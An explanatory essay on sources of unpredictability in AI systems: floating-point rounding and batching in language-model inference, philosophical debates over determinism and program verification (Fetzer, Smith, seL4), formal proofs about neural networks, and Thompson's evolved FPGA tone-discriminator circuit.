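# Sources of unpredictability in AI systems beyond their formal specification

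## What can be predicted from a formal description

Every AI system has a formal description, which is an exact statement that someone could use to try to predict its behavior. This may be its source code, its learning rule, or the parameters set by training. The system's behavior can still be hard to predict, for reasons that range from faulty chips and rounding errors to computations too long for anyone to follow.

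A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of source code that an engineer can read and weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. If someone has both and knows what question a user is about to type, can they predict the model's answer?

An AI system's exact output can sometimes be predicted from a formal description. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that lets customers check an AI answer by recomputing it, and reports the developers' own test, in which two machines with the same type of chip ran 1,000 prompts and every result across 10,000 runs agreed to the last bit. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, warns that results may differ between releases of the library and between types of processor, "even when using identical seeds". The two statements are compatible because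 EigenAI's developers had fixed the chip, the software versions and the order of operations, while PyTorch's warning is for people who have fixed much less. EigenAI's developers learned what one machine would output by running another, which is not prediction in the everyday sense.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function made of a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A program sets them during training. It starts from random weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of shifts, the developers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use.

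A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, follow a single step of the process. The network takes in all the text so far and returns one raw score, a logit, for every token in the list. A formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

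$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service model has four candidate next steps: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or refuse the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45 per cent at 2.

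To pick a token by sampling, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose share of that interval contains the number. With the probabilities above, a draw of 0.50 selects the order lookup and a draw of 0.70 selects the escalation. At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. In both cases the program adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so an early difference becomes part of the input for every later token.

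The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long stream of numbers without visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same stream, so calling language models random is imprecise. In Hydari and Iqbal's formal description, an output is a sample from a distribution while the generator's state is unspecified. Once someone fixes that state, along with the weights, the text so far, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs.

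### Levels of description

"The description" of a computing system could mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero's ordering of six levels, which runs from what somebody wants the system to do, through increasingly concrete texts, to a running physical machine. The ordering has no place for trained weights, which nobody wrote and no compiler produced, so the table adds them.

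| Level | In the case of a language model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Someone wants an assistant that answers questions | Nearly everything |
| Specification | Requirements that the answers should meet | The wording, and all cases the requirements do not cover |
| Algorithm | The layout of the network and the learning rule | The values of the weights |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the network | The weights, and the order of many additions |
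| Trained weights | The file of numbers | How the arithmetic rounds, and which seed the operator uses |
| Machine code | Instructions for one type of chip | The data that arrive while it runs, and whether the chip obeys |
| Physical chip | A particular processor carrying out the instructions | Whatever reaches it from outside |

Each level can be implemented in many ways at the level below. Different algorithms can meet the same specification, and different compilers turn the same source code into different machine code. A person or program makes a choice at every step down, and someone predicting from a higher level does not know what was chosen. The last step is different in kind because machine code is a text and a chip is a physical object. Philosophers have disputed whether a proof about the text can ever apply to the object.

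Specifications also differ from the other descriptions because they define what counts as correct behaviour. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows here, holds that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. A system that doesn't match its specification has a bug, whereas a scientific model that doesn't match the system it describes needs to be corrected. In practice, a language model's weights don't define correct behaviour, since the model may follow them perfectly and still give a dreadful answer.

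People call a system "unpredictable" either when it departs from what it ought to do or when nobody could predict its behaviour from its description. The first sense is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because, as Zhou, Casares and colleagues observe in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), there is no specification to verify such systems against. The second sense requires only a description, and descriptions are plentiful.

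### Why the order of additions changes a sum

A line of source code that adds up numbers usually doesn't determine the last digits of the answer on a real computer, even though it looks complete.

Computers store numbers that are not whole, or that may be very large or very small, in floating-point form. A floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In −3.45 × 10³, the sign is minus, the mantissa is 3.45 and the exponent is 3. Computers use base two instead of base ten, with a fixed number of bits for each part. FP32 has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision. FP16 splits its 16 bits into 1, 5 and 10, so it keeps about three digits and can't hold anything above 65,504. BF16 splits its 16 bits into 1, 8 and 7, which gives it nearly the same range as FP32 but only between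 two and three digits of precision. Developers accept this lower precision because a 16-bit weight takes half the memory of a 32-bit one.

With so few digits, the order of additions begins to matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and rounds after every step:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The second 4 disappears the same way, and the result is 1000.
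- 1000 + (4 + 4): the bracket gives 8, the sum is 1008, and this rounds to 1010.

The true answer is 1008, so both orders give a wrong result. Such rounding differences are tiny in practice but common. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01 and two smaller ones, each with its negative) in 10,000 shuffled orders. The program returned 102 different totals, all within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of zero.

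The programmer rarely chooses the order in which numbers are added. AI chips do thousands of additions at once, so the software has to split a long sum into pieces and combine the partial results. The best way to split it depends on the chip and the size of the job. PyTorch offers several interchangeable routines for attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different positions in the text. Each routine adds in its own order, and according to the documentation, their results may therefore differ in the last bits on the same input. The call to attention in the source code is the same whichever routine runs.

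### Determinism, reproducibility and predictability

Rounding does not by itself make results random, as an experiment by Thinking Machines shows. The code multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. All the results agreed to the last bit. Every multiplication involved rounding, but the order of operations was the same each time, so the rounding was too. This is called run-to-run determinism, which means that the same program, given the same inputs on the same machine, produces the same bits every time.

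Reproducibility requires more, namely getting the same result again, possibly somewhere else. *EigenAI* reports that logits from two generations of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H100, differed by around 10⁻⁷, even though the H100 machines had repeated their own results perfectly. Whether the result reproduced depends on the tolerance. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose definition *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) quotes, requires that a different team obtain the measurement "with stated precision". These logits would reproduce to five decimal places but not bit for bit.

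Predictability is the ability to say what will happen before it happens, which differs from determinism. A pseudo-random generator is deterministic, and anyone with the seed can reproduce its stream. But someone who sees only the numbers finds no pattern in them, and if the generator is of cryptographic quality, no feasible amount of analysis will reveal one. On the standard view in physics, nothing determines when a given radium atom will decay, yet a physicist can predict very accurately what fraction of a gram will remain in a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that, for finite beings trying to foresee events, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

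Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, uses a thought experiment from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman claims that she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea, and the experimenters hand her eight cups in a shuffled order. The order has to be random to her but not to the experimenters, who couldn't run the experiment without knowing which cup comes next. Eagle concludes that randomness is a kind of unpredictability. Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, likewise treat randomness as unpredictability relative to a given theory and way of measuring.

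Zhou and colleagues build the predictor into a formula. They define the unpredictability of an AI system in use as

$$\min_{\hat p \,\in\, F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big]$$

where $i$ is the task at hand, $s$ the system, $u$ the user, $V$ the outcome that somebody cares about and $v$ the value it turns out to have. $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, and $F_b$ contains every forecasting method that a budget $b$ can buy. In words: how badly does the best affordable forecaster still do? Their illustration has six self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time on average. For two of the systems, a single fact about the journey (how winding the road is, or how foggy the weather) is enough for a good forecast. Two more require both facts, and the last two defeat any simple rule. The average is identical throughout, so it tells a passenger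 nothing about whether this trip will go well.

The formula also has a slot for the grain of the prediction, because $V$ can be as coarse as one likes. A passenger wants to know whether the car will arrive safely and has no use for a forecast of every turn of the wheel. Or consider another example from the paper, a program that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments at random. Nobody can foretell which department it will pick. But anyone who always bets that it will pick the wrong one wins four times out of five. (Zhou and colleagues give this program a predictability of only 0.20, which is hard to square with their own definition, the chance that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the system succeeds.)

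### Four ways in which prediction fails

Sometimes nothing settles the outcome in advance, and the best possible forecast is a probability. Radioactive decay and quantum measurements are the usual examples. Such chance enters a language model if the operator takes the seed from a device that measures physical noise, but chance plays a smaller part in computing than everyday talk suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* examines the Commonplace Thesis, that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. The output of a pseudo-random generator is an awkward case for that thesis because it passes for random in most uses, although no chance is involved after the seed.

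A much more common problem in deployed AI is an input that the description leaves out. Companies that serve language models process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the software splits up its sums, which can change the last digits of every user's logits. Thinking Machines concludes that the server is deterministic given the complete set of requests, while each user sees results that vary for no visible reason. Other users' requests are part of the input, and the user has no access to them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces many disagreements about whether language models are deterministic to "where we draw the boundary around the 'input'".

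Even a complete description of a system may not be enough to predict its future, because something outside the system can affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism gives the example of Mary, who stays outside a little longer because a bright blue star, Sirius, catches her eye. A complete account of the solar system one month earlier would not have included the light she saw, which was still on its way. The entry also reports a proposal by the philosopher Jenann Ismael that even a full description of the world at one moment implies the future only with an added clause, "and nothing else". That clause is hard to satisfy for an AI agent that reads web pages and queries databases. Hydari and Iqbal note, for example, that fixing the random seed does not keep a web page from changing.

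Some systems are also sensitive, meaning that a tiny difference can grow into a large one, as in the weather. An engineer can copy a program's state exactly and replay it, which nobody can do with the atmosphere, so sensitivity alone does not make a program unpredictable. There must also be a difference that the description leaves out, such as a rounding difference between two chips, and sensitivity determines how much that difference matters. For a language model, it usually doesn't matter at all. In the customer-service example, the top two logits are 1.15 apart, so a shift of 10⁻⁷ is too small to change their order. When two tokens are almost tied, though, the shift can swap them, and the text continues from a different word.

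*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a company runs the model it advertises by recomputing the model's outputs with the same weights and the same seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The checking program received the company's own earlier tokens before it computed each new one, so this figure measures how well it predicted single tokens, not whole answers. If each token had an independent 2 per cent chance of a mismatch, only about 13 per cent of 100-token answers would match in full. This estimate is rough because the real chances are neither equal nor independent.

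Even if the operator has fixed the seed, the chip and the software, nobody else is using the machine, and every run gives the same bits, a person with the code and the weights can't read the model's answer off them. Nor could anyone draw up a table of answers ahead of time. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. The only known general way to find out exactly what the model will output is to run it. Philosophers call the inability to survey such a computation "opacity", and logicians have proved that no general method can answer some questions about what programs will do.

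The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut reaches its outcome faster than working through the steps. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours under a simple fixed rule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded the detail inside each block, and searched for a rule that would govern the blocks directly. They found one for some irreducible automata, and in certain cases it was simple enough to allow a shortcut. Similarly, *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of any single air molecule in an office room becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature an hour from now is much easier to predict. A language model's exact wording may be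 impossible to predict without running it, but someone who has watched it do a thousand additions may be able to predict quite well whether it will get the next one right.

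## The dispute over whether a running program can be proved correct

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) illustrates the ambition behind it with a sentence by Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. Hoare called programming an exact science and held that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be "found out from the text of the program itself" by pure deduction. On that view, a formal description is enough to predict what a program will do. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program's text can guarantee what a machine will do, and his article drew a large and angry response.

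A short program for computing factorials shows how such a proof works. The factorial of a whole number *n* is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives a program that returns 1 if *n* is 0, and otherwise returns *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. The program is right for 0. If it is right for *n* − 1, it is also right for *n*, because multiplying the factorial of *n* − 1 by *n* gives the factorial of *n*. This proves, without running the program, that it is right for every whole number from 0 upwards.

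On a computer that stores the result as a signed 32-bit integer, the same program gives the wrong answer for 13. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, and the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to whole numbers of any size, and the machine can only store numbers up to that limit. A verifier can repair this by proving a theorem about 32-bit arithmetic, with the condition that *n* is at most 12. Fetzer claimed that no number of such repairs could turn a proof about the program's text into a proof about the machine running it.

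### Two earlier attacks on verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had attacked verification on different grounds. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own terms and use the result. As an example, they described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find an error in the other's proof. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group produced another proof supporting the American result. Proofs about programs, they argued, don't go through this process because nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also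 thought that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question.

This part of their case has not held up well, because computers now check proofs that people would not read through, and the plan for verification never depended on human readers. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft written during the quarrel over Fetzer, John McCarthy (1989) recalls that verifiers had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand.

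De Millo and colleagues' second objection has lasted better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no proof covers that step. The step can be large. They report that the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

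The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

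Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Designers start from a model of the world, which has to leave most of the world out, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. If the designers forgot the moon, it will be missing from both, and the proof will still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

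He also shows that a specification can miss its author's intention even in pure arithmetic. Suppose it requires two numbers *A* and *B* whose product is a given number *C*. A program that always returns 1 and *C* provably meets it. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14 when given 14. The author can see the bad answer and tighten the wording. The moon is a harder case because nobody had noticed that anything was missing until it rose.

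Peter Ladkin argues in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) that Smith's conclusion is too broad. Leaving out details need not distort what remains. For example, "my jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions its size. A program that finds greatest common divisors needs no model of the world, since its subject is mathematics. Ladkin also borrows an argument that Berkeley used against John Locke's theory of perception. If people had access to the world only through their models, they could never tell whether a model fits. They evidently can sometimes tell, so they must have some access to the world itself, which they could then describe directly in the specification.

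Ladkin is right about the divisors, and Smith had already granted that in mathematics the relation between model and subject is fairly unproblematic. But the argument from Berkeley doesn't help much with the Thule case. Anyone at the station could see the moon, but the designers had no complete list, drawn up beforehand, of everything that might return a radar signal. Ladkin accepts that it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the requirements for a missile-warning system match its users' intentions.

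### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, agreed with De Millo and colleagues that verification must fail, but not with their reasons. His own objection would hold even if every proof were short, delightful and flawless. It runs as follows:

1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as numbers and algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process, in which stored instructions cause changes in a machine.
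3. People can know what a physical process will do only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
4. Program verification aims to guarantee, by deductive proof, what a program will do when it runs.
5. So program verification cannot achieve its aim, even in theory.

On this account, verifiers use the word "program" in two senses without marking the change. They prove something about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, and then claim the result for the program running on the machine.

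Ten researchers, including several leading verification researchers, protested in a letter to the journal. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had invented the aim in step 4. They said that he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers stated the limits of verification carefully. Fetzer replied that Hoare and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had promised such a guarantee in substance, though not in those words. He added that the compilers and operating systems his critics claimed to have verified were also physical things.

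Hoare's famous sentence doesn't settle whether anyone really held the view in step 4. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to point out that Barwise had misquoted it, omitting the phrase "in any given environment" from Hoare's description of the consequences of executing a program. Barwise replied that restoring the phrase only moved the problem to the meaning of "environment". Computer scientists use the word both for the physical surroundings of a program and for a mathematical object that represents them. If Hoare meant the surroundings, Fetzer's argument refutes his claim. If he meant the mathematical object, a proof is possible, but its usefulness depends on how well the object matches the real surroundings.

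McCarthy comes closer to actually disagreeing with Fetzer. He states the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases", which suggests that a proof would be enough in place of testing. But in the same draft he lists ways in which a verified program may still fail. The machine may break down or its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof-checking program may be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

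### Verification as applied mathematics

Barwise answers Fetzer that verification is applied mathematics. Engineers constantly prove theorems about models of physical things, and the theorems are useful when the models fit. Nobody concludes that applied mathematics is impossible because it lacks absolute certainty. Barwise accuses verifiers of what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, forgetting that a model differs from the thing it models. He finds the same fallacy in Fetzer, who mistakes the logician's notion of a formal proof, itself a mathematical model, for the proofs that mathematicians actually produce.

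Computers are also unusually easy to model, because people build them to behave like the model. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), whose letter Barwise quotes, pointed out that a physical AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like the logical function. They thought the gap too small to give Fetzer's objection much weight. Barwise worried more about modelling a computer's surroundings. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the people who use an air-traffic system. A proof that the system will do its job needs a model of those people, including their beliefs, wishes and skill with a mouse.

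Another reply concerns what "correct" means. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) objects that Fetzer forgot about specifications. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically true, such as "the output is 7 or it is not 7", every program meets it and the proof takes one line. This refutes the bare statement that no running program can be proved correct. But a broken computer meets the same specification, so the proof gives no information about what the machine will do.

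Ladkin's 1996 paper has a more useful method. Let *P* be the property that the system should have when its hardware works. He rewrites the specification as "either the hardware has failed or *P*", which is the same as "if the hardware has not failed, then *P*". If *P* turns out to be false, the operator knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. The method works only if hardware failure can be detected without checking *P*. If "failed" just means that *P* did not hold, the specification can never be false and is as empty as the sentence about 7.

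The general form of such a theorem is

$$(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

where the $A_i$ are assumptions, for instance that the processor does what its manual describes and that the compiler translates correctly. A proof can establish the whole conditional, and the conditional is about a physical machine. That is a real correction to step 1 of Fetzer's argument. What no proof can do is establish the assumptions about the physical machine, so *P* by itself always rests partly on experience. Hardly anyone in the quarrel denied this. Fetzer, for his part, protested in an online exchange that he had "consistently maintained" that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and he cited pages of his 1988 article to show it. The argument therefore survives as a point about unconditional guarantees. It gives no reason to think that a conditional guarantee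 is worthless, and the value of one depends on how many assumptions it needs and how well people can check them.

### What a verified system still assumes

The best-known test case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler but not the one about the hardware.

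Lawrence Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), asked Klein what his team still tests. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code, for example to confirm that the interface described in the proof is the one people intended. This last kind of test checks the informal step that bothered De Millo and colleagues.

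Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy came close to claiming this in his statement of the goal. Paulson also replies that $E = mc^2$ is a mathematical theorem with dramatic effects in the real world. This reply is weaker than it looks, because physicists trust the equation because of measurements, the kind of support that Fetzer said claims about anything physical need.

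His argument is stronger when he compares proofs with tests. A driver who has taken a car around the block can guess how it will climb a hill. A program is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it. Testing will probably never try that case, whereas a proof covers every number of leaves, provided that the model includes leaves.

Paulson writes that the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. He mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts. If a proof is valid, verified code can violate its specification only when one of the assumptions is false. The record he describes is therefore evidence that the assumptions have held up in practice. (Paulson is a creator of Isabelle, the proof software that Klein's team used, so he is hardly a neutral witness,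 but he doesn't claim that the record amounts to a guarantee.)

### Can software malfunction?

If a proved program can still give a wrong result, it would help to know what kind of failure that is. Before they helped write *On malfunctioning software*, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero divided miscomputation into errors of design and operational malfunctions. An error of design is the producer's fault and may enter at any stage from the specification down to the code. In an operational malfunction, a physical part fails, as when a fan stops and the processor overheats.

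Floridi and colleagues also distinguish two ways a thing can malfunction. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can reasonably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also causes avoidable harm. Their example is a kitchen range, sold without an adequate heat shield, that cooked well but scorched the floor.

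Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds, so no copy does worse than the others, and the fault lies in the design. If a scratch on a disc corrupts one copy, they count that as a hardware failure. A kind of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another kind. For example, a word processor might restart whenever somebody indents Arabic text, while a rival program handles the same text without trouble. Even then, they trace the misfunction to design. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* did exactly what its code instructed, but it used a file with the same name as one that Windows needs in order to start, and thousands of computers would not start up.

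Whether software counts as dysfunctional depends largely on what it is compared with. Floridi and colleagues allow that a camera model that never takes a picture could count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the program that adds seems dysfunctional compared with programs that multiply. The safest version of their claim is that two identical copies of a program cannot differ in quality unless something outside the program causes the difference.

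The same goes for a neural network. Two copies of a weights file are identical, so neither can be the defective one. They may still produce different text on two types of chip because of rounding. This is not an operational malfunction, since both chips are working correctly. It is a design error only if somebody required identical output, which is usually not the case.

The missing requirement causes more trouble when a language model gives a bad answer, such as an invented court case. If the model computed the answer correctly from its weights, this is not an operational malfunction. It is also hard to call it a design error, because nobody specified what the probabilities should be for this question. The developers did choose a training procedure, but a fluent, plausible, false citation may score quite well on predicting the next token. The answer can still be judged by comparison with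 those of other models. If other models answer the question without inventing anything, the harm was avoidable, and people have reason to prefer those models. That fits the definition of misfunction, and it is also roughly how people judge language models in practice.

### Proofs about neural networks

A network's weights define a function exactly, so it is possible to prove theorems about the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for a set of small networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, that advise an aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network will advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, which testing could not do.

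McCarthy had used almost the same example, an imagined program that directs landings at an airport, to distinguish two kinds of specification. The program's "illocutionary" specification relates its inputs to its outputs, for example that it clears an aircraft to land only after receiving a report that the runway is free. Its "perlocutionary" specification is that the aircraft land safely. He took the terms from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes commanding people to do something from getting them to do it. Mathematics alone can settle whether the program meets its illocutionary specification. Whether it meets the perlocutionary one also depends on sensors, radios and whether pilots obey, so a proof would need a theory of how pilots behave. The theorem about the strong right turn concerns an illocutionary specification.

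Even a theorem about a network's inputs and outputs may not hold for the network that runs, because many verification methods treat its arithmetic as exact, while computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found images for which a verifier had certified that no small change would alter the network's classification, but small changes did alter it when the network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The factorial program fails at 13 for a similar reason. The remedy is again to prove the theorem about the arithmetic the computer performs, including its rounding, which takes more work.

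Some researchers want to extend proofs of this sort to far more capable systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that the only way to control advanced AI is to build it so that it provably meets its requirements. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed three components for such a guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. By making the proof relative to the world model, they accept Smith's point. Their guarantee is perlocutionary in McCarthy's sense, and they accept that it needs a theory of the things the AI will affect.

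Critics question whether anyone can write that theory. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols and much weaker ones about the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve systems such as human bodies and societies. No model of these is nearly detailed enough, and nobody could measure the starting conditions that such a model would need. This objection is more damaging than Fetzer's. A processor is physical too, but its makers designed it to match a short description and can test whether it does, whereas the human immune system was not designed to match any description.

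Supporters can answer that a proof need not cover everything an AI will do. It may be enough to prove that the system stays within certain limits, or to have the AI write a small, simple program for a particular task and verify that program instead. This makes the proof much easier, and for some tasks it also shrinks the world model. For a machine that synthesises DNA to order, for example, a proof could show that the control program never tells the hardware to make any sequence on a given list. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list contains every dangerous sequence.

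## Evolved circuits that depended on their physical chip

Computers usually behave as specified because engineers design them to. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, dropped the usual design rules and let an automatic search rearrange the components of a physical chip until they performed a task. Nobody could explain the resulting circuit from its logic diagram.

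### The tone experiment

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by writing bits into its memory. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells, which allows roughly 10⁵⁴² configurations.

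The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, voltages that switch between low and high. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

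The search was a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from the current generation, favouring high-scoring strings as parents. It often spliced two parents together and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

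To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, then

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them to give a score of zero to any circuit that merely passed its input to its output, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits. The formula counts any difference between the average outputs, however small. Earlier experiments had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and they had failed.

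The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The run ended at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

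### What the analysis found

Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then held cells at a constant 0 or 1, keeping each change if the circuit worked as well as before. He could not do this to the remaining 32 cells without impairing the circuit. Some of these had no path to the output. One of them computed a result that was not used anywhere, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

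Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later found that the unconnected cells all lay on or beside the path of certain signals, and that their influence resembled a small change in the time those signals took to arrive. It was much harder to explain how the circuit measured the length of a pulse. Its output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and it settled within 200 nanoseconds of that moment. While the input was high, the circuit became completely static, as far as they could measure. The high part of the wave lasts 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. So the output depended on the length of a pause during which no gate was switching.

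Something in the chip must have changed slowly during the pause. Thompson and Layzell guessed that charge was building up or leaking away in some unintended capacitance, but they couldn't confirm it.

The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During the run, the chip's case was at about 31 °C, plus or minus 5 degrees. At that temperature, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, with rapid switching in between. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could time the input only against the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

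He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The string that had been fittest did about 7 per cent worse there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit's performance also deteriorated on a second, nominally identical chip. Retellings sometimes overstate these results by saying that the circuit failed completely anywhere but in its original location.

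In 2022, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported that a replication on a current chip from another manufacturer also produced a working tone discriminator. The method therefore doesn't rely on a peculiarity of one 1990s product.

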